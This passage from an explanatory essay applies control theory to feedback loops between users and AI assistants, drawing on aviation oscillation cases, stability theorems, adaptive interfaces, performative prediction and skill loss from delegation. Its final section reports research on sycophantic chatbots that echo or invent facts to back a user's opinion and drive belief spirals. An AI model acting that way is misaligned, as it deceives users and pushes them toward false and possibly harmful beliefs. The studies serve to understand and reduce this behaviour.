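The resemblance doesn't justify many further conclusions, because the crossover model comes from people who were tracking something continuously, with practice and full attention. The MIT slides call human modelling "notoriously problematic" outside such tasks, and a user who edits her calendar over breakfast may not fit the model at all. Still, the finding that people change how they correct to suit what they are correcting is a useful warning. Her gain with one assistant may not carry over to another, and the problem is harder when the assistant is adjusting to her at the same time.

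### When a sound pilot and a sound aircraft oscillate

A pilot-induced oscillation is an unwanted swinging of an aircraft that the pilot's own corrections keep going. It can happen to a skilled pilot in a working aircraft. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes the crash of a YF-22, a prototype American fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base on 25 April 1992. The pilot made one low pass over the runway without trouble. On the second, he selected the afterburners and raised the landing gear, and the nose began to pitch up and down at about 40 feet. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was destroyed.

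The pilot first thought that something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. Raising the gear had changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick, and because the thrust-vectoring nozzles were on, the new response was much stronger than the designers intended for low, slow flight. Test procedures required the nozzles to be off at low altitude, but the team had left them on. Testing the pilot or the aircraft separately would not easily have revealed a fault in either, and even simulators with pilots at the controls failed to reproduce the event.

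Pilots doing precise work usually have little room for such a change. The National Research Council puts the typical gain margin at about 1.5, so a 50% rise in the loop's gain would bring it to the edge of instability. The calendar's margin may be even smaller. With week-old figures and gains of 0.4 each, *K* is 0.8 and the pair settle. If a model update raises the assistant's gain to 0.7, *K* becomes 1.1 and the swings grow, even though nobody has changed a goal or given a bad instruction.

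Delay can also jump when a control surface reaches its speed limit, because the surface is still travelling one way after the pilot has reversed the stick. The YF-22's tail and nozzles were moving as fast as they could for most of the event. In a 1993 crash of the Swedish JAS 39 fighter in Stockholm, this effect raised the delay between stick movement and the aircraft's pitch response from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. At Hess's crossover frequency, 0.8 seconds would exceed the limit on delay even before counting the pilot's own. A cap on how many changes an assistant can make per night can also add delay, even though it seems cautious. If the assistant drops the excess changes, the cap limits the swings. If it queues them, large corrections arrive late, and delay does the most harm when corrections are large.

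Gradual testing doesn't reliably reveal instability. In trials of an F-14 with a slower backup control system, the crew approached a refuelling tanker in stages and found the handling excellent until about 5 feet from the hose. On contact, the aircraft pitched violently. Recordings from a later trial showed that the pilot's inputs tripled in size as he switched from holding formation to hitting a small target. A user's corrections may grow just as sharply in the week before a deadline, after months without calendar problems.

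### Two guarantees that need no exact model

The limits above depend on knowing the equation. Griggs, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) describe two theorems that don't require the equation, and rank them among the most important results on the stability of connected systems.

The small-gain theorem defines a system's gain as the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, over every input it could receive. If two systems are each stable and the product of their gains is below 1, connecting them in a loop keeps them stable. Lecture notes from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, prove it in a few lines. Let *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ be the gains, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the sizes of the outside disturbances, and *e*₁ the size of the signal entering the first system. One trip round the loop gives

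*e*₁ ≤ *r*₁ + *γ*₂(*r*₂ + *γ*₁*e*₁)

and therefore *e*₁ ≤ (*r*₁ + *γ*₂*r*₂)/(1 − *γ*₁*γ*₂), which is finite as long as *γ*₁*γ*₂ is below 1.

This argument uses only the sizes of the gains. As Schuster (2024) points out in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, phase does not matter, so neither does delay. In the calendar example, the user and her calendar form one system and the assistant is the other. If she works from current figures and her gain *kH* is at most 1, a steady push of 1 hour per round moves her calendar by 1/*kH* hours, so the first system's gain is 1/*kH*. The assistant's gain is *kA*. The product of the two gains is below 1 when *kA* < *kH*, meaning that the assistant corrects more gently than she does. The calendar then settles no matter how old the assistant's figures are.

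The theorem is conservative. When both parties have current figures and *kH* is 0.3, the calendar settles for any *kA* below 1.7, but the theorem guarantees this only for values below 0.3. In an example in lecture notes from KTH (2010), the product is below 1 only if the feedback gain is under one half, although that loop would settle for any positive constant gain.

Passivity, by contrast, gives a stability condition that doesn't depend on the size of the gains. A passive system can't give out more energy than it has taken in, where "energy" is any suitable measure of stored disturbance. Springs and shock absorbers are passive. If two passive systems oppose each other in a feedback loop, and at least one of them steadily dissipates energy in a strict enough sense, the loop is stable however strong the corrections are. This guarantee doesn't hold if the corrections are badly timed, because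 a late correction may push the error in the direction it is already moving. In week 4 of the table, for example, the calendar is at 47.6 hours, but the user adds half an hour because the previous week's figure was below 40.

Applying the small-gain condition to a language-based assistant requires a bound on how strongly it can react. For neural networks, this is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)*, a review, explains that self-attention, the core mechanism of today's language models, has no such bound over all possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers (2025)* points out that real inputs are finite, so a finite constant exists in practice. That constant may still be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse,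 Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with provable bounds. A model with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of the text fragments in its test. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

That number is a worst case, and Newhouse and colleagues found that the model's internal signals stayed far below that limit. It also measures sensitivity to any change in the input, while a user cares only about how many hours the assistant moves when the week is too full. That narrower gain is easier to limit from outside the model. If the program that carries out the assistant's edits compared each one with a target set by the user, and refused any change that went the wrong way or exceeded 20% of the current error, the assistant's gain on weekly hours would be at most 0.2, whatever the language model proposed. With current figures, its corrections would also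 always oppose the error, as passivity requires. But the rule protects only the quantity it measures, so an assistant could obey it and still replace the user's favourite meeting with a dull one of the same length.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend a similar division of labour for engineered systems. The LLM slowly adjusts targets and limits, while a simpler controller with proven behaviour makes fast corrections in an inner loop. They treat the LLM's slow answers as delays, its failed calls as lost messages, and its hallucinations as disturbances, all problems that control engineers already know how to handle. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the LLM's errors are bounded with high enough probability, the system should stay within a range that grows with those errors and with the time between calls. Du and Chan present this as a design template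 rather than a theorem, and they see the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

The user is no easier to certify than the model. In *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2024) address part of this problem for a person and a machine that control the same equipment over wireless links. They derive a sufficient condition for stability when the person's reaction time varies at random, with each lag depending on the one before, and they don't assume a particular rule for how the person steers. They tested the approach by having a person and a controller balance a pole on a moving cart together. This task is much closer to flying than to scheduling, but a similar condition for assistants would at least not assume that every user has a fixed *kH*.

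### A budget for switching and delay

An always-on assistant can also change its own way of working, and a change can upset a loop even when each way of working is fine by itself. Eslami and Yu, whose five levels of agency include switching strategies and revising goals, derive a condition under which such a loop remains stable:

*γ* > *L*θ*ρ* + *L*d*η* + *β**τ̄* + ln *ν*σ/*τ*σ + ln *ν*c/*τ*c

The left side, *γ*, is how fast disturbances die out while the agent changes nothing about itself. Each term on the right reduces that margin. The first two account for adapting at rate *ρ* and revising goals and other design choices at rate *η*, with each rate multiplied by how sensitive the loop is to it. The third accounts for delay, where *τ̄* is the largest total delay from sensing, reasoning, calling tools and deciding to switch. The last two account for switching strategies and rearranging the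 workflow. A switch can multiply the measured disturbance by up to *ν*, so the reduction gets smaller as the average time *τ* between switches grows.

Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget, because using more of it on one item leaves less for the others. An assistant that waits on slow tools or learns quickly has to switch strategies less often. This can mean passing up the strategy that looks best at a given decision. An assistant that picks whichever strategy looks best every night might protect focus time on Monday, accept every invitation on Tuesday, and keep the calendar from ever settling.

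They tested the condition on a small simulated system with two modes, each stable by itself. With no delay or adaptation, the formula required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and in simulation the boundary lay close to that. Two further runs combined all the effects:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Available margin *γ* | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
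| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The first run converged and the second diverged. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remainder is a reliable early warning, but two runs, one of which exceeded its budget more than eightfold, are weak evidence. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a loop that slightly exceeds its budget may still be stable.

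The budget would be hard to apply to a real assistant for two reasons that Eslami and Yu acknowledge. Nobody has a systematic way to estimate the sensitivities for a language model, and when different agents control different terms, no single agent can check the total. With a calendar, the developer decides how often the model changes, the assistant determines how often it switches strategy, and much of the delay depends on when the user looks at it.

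### Ways to calm the loop, and what they cost

Lowering the gain is the simplest remedy. If the user and the assistant in the table both reduced their gains from 0.6 to 0.4, *K* would fall to 0.8 and the swings would die out. But weaker corrections let outside disturbances have a larger effect. With the current figures, lowering *K* from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the effect of the manager's invitations from 5 hours to 10, and the calendar takes about twice as long to recover from a single bad week. If only the user corrects less, the calendar also settles closer to the assistant's target.

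Fresher figures allow stronger corrections, and it may be enough for one party to have them. If the assistant in the table reads the current calendar while the user still works from last week's summary, the swings shrink by about 23% a week, with both gains still at 0.6. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, since software can check a calendar at any moment. Speeding up the user would mean more interruptions, and some mistakes would still surface late.

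A dead band is a range of errors that a controller ignores. Many small edits are not worth making, and a dead band keeps the user and the assistant from trading them endlessly. It helps only if the ranges they tolerate overlap. If the user tolerates 38 to 42 hours and the assistant 48 to 52, at least one of them is always dissatisfied. A dead band also doesn't fix an excessive gain. After a large enough disturbance, the calendar in the table would leave the band and the swings could grow as before. For switching between strategies, Eslami and Yu propose a related rule, hysteresis, in which the case for a new strategy must pass one threshold before the agent switches to it and an opposite threshold before the agent switches back. This guarantees a minimum time between switches, but the agent sometimes keeps the worse strategy for a while.

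Giving each quantity a single owner removes the second gain. With *K* = 0.6, either party in the table would settle the calendar alone. The 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya shows what can happen without a clear owner. According to the National Research Council, the pilot accidentally triggered the go-around mode, and the engaged autopilots trimmed the stabiliser to raise the nose while the crew used the elevators to push it down and continue the landing. Both were acting on the same pitch angle. By the time the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was so far out of trim that it pitched up to 52.6 degrees and stalled.

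In a calendar, the user might control the total number of hours while the assistant controls the order of meetings within a day. She then loses its help with the total, including in noticing her own mistakes. The two decisions are also rarely separate, since reordering a day can push a meeting into the evening. Having the assistant propose changes for her to approve also gives her control, as long as she really considers them. If she approves everything, the loop again includes the assistant's gain.

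Pilots can also stop an oscillation already in progress by letting go of the stick. Hess's rating scale for aircraft includes cases in which the pilot must release or freeze the controls to recover. This works if the aircraft is stable by itself and there is enough height to wait for the oscillation to die out. The National Research Council warns that a pilot close to the ground or to another aircraft may have neither the option nor the time. A user can do something similar by pausing the assistant for a week or two. She has to pause the assistant and not just her own corrections, because if she stops correcting it and leaves it running, the calendar will settle at 50 hours.

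## Stability when both sides learn

The limits on gain and delay assume that the user and the assistant keep correcting in the same way. But an always-on assistant adapts to its user's edits while the user adapts to its behavior, which engineers call co-adaptation. The combined gain *K* then changes over time and becomes part of the system's state.

A pair can start well within the stability limits and become unstable as both parties learn. In the calendar example with week-old figures, *K* has to stay below 1. Suppose both parties start with gains of 0.4. The calendar settles at 45 hours, which is 5 too many for the user and 5 too few for the assistant. If each responds by raising its gain by 5% a week, *K* passes 1 after five weeks. The calendar doesn't visibly change then, because it stays at its resting point until something disturbs it. The next holiday or crisis starts swings that grow,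 even though the pair would have passed a stability test in the first week.

### Two learners and a 100-word summary

Suppose a user wants a 100-word summary. She asks for 100 words and gets 200, because the assistant has learned to write twice as much as she requests. She halves her request to 50. Meanwhile, the assistant gathers from her reaction that its summaries are too long and halves its multiplier from 2 to 1, so she gets 50 words. She then doubles her request while the assistant doubles its multiplier, and she gets 200 again. This can go on forever, although either correction alone would have produced 100 words.

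The length is the request times the multiplier, so it helps to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Let *e* = log₂(length/100), which is 1 at 200 words, 0 at 100 and −1 at 50. The adaptation rates *aH* and *aA* are the shares of this error that the human and the assistant each try to remove in a round. She lowers the logarithm of her request by *aHe*, and the assistant lowers the logarithm of its multiplier by *aAe*, so

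next *e* = (1 − *aH* − *aA*)*e*

In the story both rates are 1, so each round multiplies the error by −1. The pair settles only if the sum of the rates is between 0 and 2. The table gives the length in words for several sums, all of them illustrative:

| Sum of rates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 141 | 119 | 109 | 104 | 102 |
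| 1.0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.7 | 200 | 62 | 140 | 79 | 118 | 89 |
| 2.0 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 2.2 | 200 | 44 | 271 | 30 | 421 | 18 |

The error shrinks fastest when the two rates add up to 1, so two equal rates can be a very poor match. If the user removes 30% of the error per round, the assistant does best to remove 70%, and if the user always removes all of it at once, the assistant does best not to adapt at all.

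The rule has the same form as the calendar's, but this pair has infinitely many resting points instead of one, because any request and multiplier whose product is 100 will do. With rates of 0.9 for her and 0.1 for the assistant, she ends up asking for 54 words and getting 100. If a model update then resets the multiplier to 1, the same request gets her 54 words.

### Learning rates in adaptive interfaces

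Engineers who build brain-machine interfaces have studied this problem for longer than assistant developers have. In these interfaces, an algorithm called a decoder turns recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a prosthetic limb. The user learns which activity moves the cursor, while the decoder may also be learning what her activity means. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023), a review of the field, reports that models of such pairs can become unstable if the two learning rates don't suit each other. It also reports that retraining the decoder completely every day disrupts the user's learning, whereas people and animals can still build up skill if the decoder adapts only occasionally. The brain takes several days to learn a new decoder, so daily retraining replaces each one before the user has learned it. An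 assistant that changes its habits every night might disrupt its user's learning in the same way.

*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) works out the limits for a simple case. A user turns a target at position 1 into a muscle signal of strength *E*, and the decoder multiplies the signal by *D*, so the cursor lands at *DE*. Each side has a sum to minimize, made up of the squared distance to the target, (1 − *DE*)², and a penalty for effort, which is *λE*² for the user and *λD*² for the decoder. In every round, the user adjusts *E* and the decoder adjusts *D*, each in the direction that lowers its own sum, with a step proportional to its learning rate.

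With *λ* = ½, the pair converges if each learning rate is between 0 and 1, and converges fastest if both are ½. The limits are separate here, unlike the shared limit in the word example, because at exactly *λ* = ½ the effect of one party's small changes on the other's next step cancels out. If we repeat the calculation with almost no penalty for effort, the effect returns and the sum of the two rates has to stay below 1. (A rate of ½ here corresponds to a rate of 1 in the word example.) The penalty also makes the cursor come to rest short of the target, at 1 − *λ*, which is halfway there when *λ* is ½.

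In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested the approach with 14 people who steered a cursor with their forearm muscles while the decoder adapted. They report that how well people tracked the target depended on the decoder's learning rate but not on its starting values. Raising the penalty on the decoder's effort changed how much effort the users made without changing their performance.

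These experiments can show that a learning rate suits the user and decoder as a pair, but not how fast the user herself was learning. The team estimated each user's strategy by fitting a linear relationship between what was on the screen and her muscle activity. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) points out that the decoder also changes what appears on the screen, and constructs two users, one who never changes and one who does, whose estimates are identical. Adding small random changes to the decoder could help tell the two apart, but no one has done this yet.

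### Does the machine need to learn?

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, question whether the decoder should adapt at all. They call the user's way of turning intentions into neural activity the encoder, and score each combination of encoder and decoder by the average squared error of the resulting movement. When both sides adapt, they take turns searching for the combination with the lowest error, and the search can do no better than find it. A designer who can calculate that combination in advance could install its decoder, leave it fixed, and let the user learn the matching encoder.

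The argument holds only if the user wants to reduce the same error and can learn the best encoder. The designer must also know what the user can learn and be able to solve the optimisation problem. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that any of these conditions could fail, but add that the same gaps in knowledge make an adaptive decoder hard to tune. In a simulator that needs no brain implant, people learned to use the fixed decoders the method produced.

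Other work favours co-adaptation, but it conflicts with Merel and colleagues' conclusion less than it seems to, because they compare co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder rather than an arbitrary one. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) argues that co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) reports simulations in which it does better than user learning alone, but De Santis's interface has no information about the user's task, so no one could have optimised it for that task.

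An assistant's developer is usually closer to De Santis's position, since nobody can calculate the ideal assistant for a person whose wishes are unknown. But adaptation is only useful for what the developer didn't know beforehand. For the length of a summary, the best multiplier is obviously 1. If the assistant always wrote the length the user asked for, she would have nothing to learn and there would be no oscillation.

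### Pilots who adapt with a delay

The crossover model describes a pilot who has already adjusted to an aircraft. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) models the adjustment itself. The simulated pilot compares the aircraft's motion with the motion the crossover model would produce, and changes its gains to reduce the difference. Each gain changes in proportion to this difference times the signal that the gain multiplies. Because of the reaction delay, the pilot must also predict where the aircraft will be when a command takes effect, partly from the commands it has just given. Beer game players tend to skip the equivalent step when they forget the orders they have already placed.

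Tohidi and Yildiz prove that there is some maximum delay below which the difference shrinks to zero and everything stays bounded. The proof assumes that the aircraft is linear, the delay is constant and known, the dynamics of the pilot's muscles are known, and some set of gains would match the reference motion exactly. The aircraft can have unknown parameters, but it doesn't learn.

They tested the model on 11 students who used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. After 70 seconds, the simulated machine changed. In one version it began responding 50% more strongly and returning to rest half as fast. The pilot model had a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4.5 radians per second. Their product, 1.35, is not far below the stability limit of 1.57. The model's results nearly always stayed within the range of the students' results, and the average difference between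 model and student was close to zero for all three types of machine, whether the change was sudden or gradual. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so it is a weak test of whether the model reproduces how people adapt from moment to moment.

In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, Habboush and Yildiz (2022) let the machine learn too. An adaptive controller stabilises the aircraft while an adaptive pilot steers the combined system. The proof again holds up to a maximum reaction delay, but it guarantees only that the tracking error ends up within some range. Faster learning by the pilot narrows that range but also lowers the maximum delay, so the proof covers slow-reacting pilots only if they learn slowly enough.

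Their simulation shows that a machine can learn too slowly. It used a Boeing 747 with dynamics altered to make it unstable by itself, and after 35 seconds the elevator lost 40% of its effect. With a controller learning rate of 1, the aircraft followed the target well. At 0.01, tracking got much worse, and the pilot's commands swung rapidly between their limits because the pilot had to make up for what the controller hadn't learned. No people took part, but a user who has just changed jobs might be in a similar position with an assistant that takes months to notice.

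### Retraining on people who react

Developers also retrain a model on data from many users, whose behaviour partly depends on the previous version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Performative Prediction*. The name refers to predictions that influence what they predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that people produce when the developer deploys that model, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the model's loss on a data point *z*. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from the current model:

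*θ*ₜ₊₁ = argmin over *θ* of E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is people's sensitivity, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The shift is the average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity *γ* is the least curvature of the loss, so when *γ* is large, the loss rises steeply on every side of its minimum.

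If the model changes by an amount *d*, the data shift by at most *εd*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most *βεd*. If the loss has curvature of at least *γ*, this moves its minimum by at most *βεd*/*γ*. When *βε*/*γ* is below 1, each retraining therefore changes the model less than the one before.

In an invented example, a calendar assistant sets its default meeting length to the average length users chose under the previous default. Users choose 20 minutes plus half the default. With squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is ½, so the condition holds. Starting from 20 minutes, the default goes to 30, 35 and 37.5, and settles at 40. If users instead added the whole default to 20 minutes, *ε* would be 1 and each retraining would make meetings 20 minutes longer. In the stable case, the assistant predicts the 40-minute choice perfectly, but its default helped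 cause that choice.

The theorem doesn't directly cover today's language models, because a neural network's loss has many valleys and flat regions and therefore no positive *γ*. It also assumes that people react only to the current model, whereas a user's habits depend on months of earlier versions. Still, the condition suggests two practical ways to stabilize the loop: making users less dependent on the model's output and limiting how far each retraining moves the model.

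### How sensible delegation can lose a skill

A pair can also converge to a state that the user would never have chosen. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly decides how much of a certain kind of work to hand over to AI. Let *s* be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, *p* the share of tasks they delegate, and *s*ₐ the AI's skill. The two equations are

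d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *s*ₐ)²]

The first equation resembles the one for capability in the enrichment-paradox model, with Δ as the rate of forgetting. In the second, (1 − *s*)² and (1 − *s*ₐ)² are the expected losses from doing a task alone and from delegating it, so people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. The constant *κ* sets how quickly they change their habits. The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

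If the delegated share of work, *p*, never changes, skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*) wherever it started. A person who delegates 30% of the work, with Δ = 2, ends up with a skill of 0.54. Once people adjust their delegation, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A saddle point lies between them, where a tiny disturbance can send the system toward either outcome. A boundary through this point separates the starting positions that lead to each one.

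We can see how this happens by solving the equations with the paper's default values, *s*ₐ = 0.5, Δ = 2 and *κ* = 3. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of the work first improves to about 0.43. They also delegate more, because the AI is still slightly better. Eventually they practise too little to make up for forgetting, so their skill falls and the AI looks even better by comparison. If the same person starts by delegating only 10%, they overtake the AI, begin to delegate less, and end with full skill.

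The person who loses the skill always judges correctly whether they or the AI would do the next task better. At the start, delegating 30% lowers their average loss from 0.36 to 0.33. But they don't account for how today's choice affects tomorrow's skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the benefit is temporary for anyone who starts below the AI's level, since a person without AI would eventually do better. They also prove that a more capable AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome.

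That proof optimistically assumes that people always reach perfect skill if they practise long enough. If someone's skill would level off at 0.7 and the AI's is 0.9, full delegation gives better results for as long as the AI is available, but the person still loses the ability to do the work and probably some of the ability to notice when the AI does it badly. The complete loss of skill is also an artefact of the simplest version of the model. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's output, there are still two outcomes, but people keep some skill in the bad one.

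### Evidence of skill loss

Recent studies support parts of this model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. These were experienced doctors, so the result fits the forgetting term. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

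In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a programming library that was new to them. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. This supports the idea that people learn less from work they hand over, but a single session can't show whether they lose skills they already had.

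The experiments on maths and writing that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reviewed gave more mixed results, and Huang and Vishnoi note that effects differ between users. It would be hard to fit all these results with one forgetting rate Δ for every kind of assistance.

None of these studies tested the loop itself. To do that, researchers would have to follow people for months and see whether their falling skill leads them to delegate more, and whether people who start on opposite sides of the boundary end up far apart. Huang and Vishnoi propose doing this by recording which tasks people delegate and occasionally giving them randomly chosen tasks to do alone, but they have only tried this on synthetic data. An assistant could run the same check by sometimes leaving a week's scheduling to its user, who would also get some practice.

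## Belief spirals between a user and an agreeable assistant

In most of the loops so far, the user and the assistant corrected errors, and problems arose when they corrected too strongly or too late. An assistant that agrees too easily produces positive feedback instead. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy. Suppose the user with the calendar suspects that a colleague is scheduling meetings to keep her out of them. She mentions this to the assistant, which points to two meetings that clashed with her other appointments. She comes back more certain and states her suspicion more strongly, and the assistant finds a third meeting.

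### When a belief feeds on itself

Let *e* be the distance between her belief and what the evidence supports, in log-odds. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. They are 0 at 50%, and independent pieces of evidence simply add to them. Between conversations she retains a share *r* of the deviation, because suspicions fade and other things contradict them. Each conversation feeds back a further share *f*. Then

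next *e* = (*r* + *f*)*e*

and the deviation grows when *r* + *f* is above 1.

Suppose she is 60% sure of something for which the evidence is evenly balanced, and *r* is 0.9. After 20 conversations, her confidence falls to 54% if *f* is 0.05 but rises to 94% if *f* is 0.2. The share fed back, *f*, is the fraction of her conviction that the assistant echoes multiplied by the fraction of that echo she takes on. An *f* of 0.2 could mean that the assistant echoes half of her conviction and she takes on 40% of the echo, so either of them can bring the loop below the threshold by reducing their own fraction.

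The small-gain theorem gives the same limit. A steady push of 1 moves her belief by 1/(1 − *r*), and the assistant's gain is *f*, so the product of the gains is *f*/(1 − *r*), which is below 1 exactly when *r* + *f* is below 1. The theorem's limit is exact here, unlike in the calendar example, because the two parties always push in the same direction.

### An ideal reasoner and a flattering bot

Does a spiral require careless thinking? Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

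1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as news items. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability 1 − *π* it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability *π* it reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
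4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The bot isn't trying to convince her of either answer. It only validates her latest statement, and any lasting belief comes from the loop.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point in 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of *π*. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot but occurred in half of the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic. Every value of *π* above zero, even 0.1, produced significantly more spirals than the impartial bot. A comparison bot that invented facts at random, ignoring the user's opinion, caused significantly fewer spirals than the sycophant at every positive *π*, so the sycophant's extra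 harm comes from its feedback to the user's opinion.

With the paper's settings, this loop becomes self-sustaining when the share of sycophantic reports, *π*, exceeds 1/6. Each report multiplies the user's odds by 3/2 or 2/3, so she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12. With an impartial bot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or just under 0.8%. If a user is already almost certain of the false answer, all the sycophantic reports support her, while three fifths of the impartial ones contradict her, so contradictions make up 0.6(1 − *π*) of what she hears. When *π* is above 1/6, this share is below one half and she stays almost certain. A bot that flatters less often will eventually lead her back to the truth, though she may have cancelled a vaccination by then.

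Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a belief spiral. That is debatable because, unlike many people, the simulated user has nobody else to ask and is completely sure that the bot is impartial. The Decoder, a news site about AI, objects that the model reduces complex beliefs to one yes-or-no question and that real users probably behave very differently. The simulations still show that good reasoning alone isn't enough protection.

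### Limiting the bot to the truth

As one remedy, Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that can report only true facts but can still choose which ones. It resembles a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but is still rewarded in training for pleasing people. Spirals became less common because the bot sometimes has nothing agreeable to report. When the user voices the false opinion, both facts it could report contradict her 36% of the time. In the calculation above, this raises the threshold for a self-sustaining false belief from a *π* of 17% to about 42%.

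The rate of spirals still rose with *π*, and was significantly higher than with the impartial bot even at *π* = 0.1, because a selection of true facts can also mislead. If this bot is always sycophantic, the user's belief tends toward the truth only while she assigns the truth a probability above 29%. Three misleading reports at the start are enough to put her below that level.

People seem to be vulnerable to this kind of selection. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot supplied another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits the rule but can't reveal that the guess is too narrow.

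When the chatbot presented random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose, only 5.9% did, while average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. Results were similar when the chatbot was instructed to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4% finding the rule and average confidence rising by 9.5 points. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but their confidence fell by 57 points, so they knew they hadn't found the rule. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, which makes the comparison of confidence less certain. The task was short and nothing depended on it, so it can't show how strongly people would hold a belief that matters to them.

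### Warning the user

The other remedy is for the user to know that the bot may be sycophantic, though not how often. She begins by treating every value of *π* as equally likely, and infers both *π* and the truth about vaccines from the bot's reports. If the reports follow her opinions too closely, she discounts them and her belief stays near 50%. She rarely becomes sure of a falsehood, though she doesn't learn the truth from such a bot either.

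Spirals were much less common among informed users. PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the study, points out that the chart for these users has an axis that goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive ones. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5, but became less common from 0.6 upward because constant flattery is easy to detect. A moderate sycophant is harder to handle because much of what it reports is informative, so the user is right to listen but can't tell which reports were flattery.

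Probability theory also limits how often such a user can go wrong. If her model of the bot is correct, she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of *π* she considers possible. This limit is close to the 0.8% limit for an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase affects many people when a product has a billion users.

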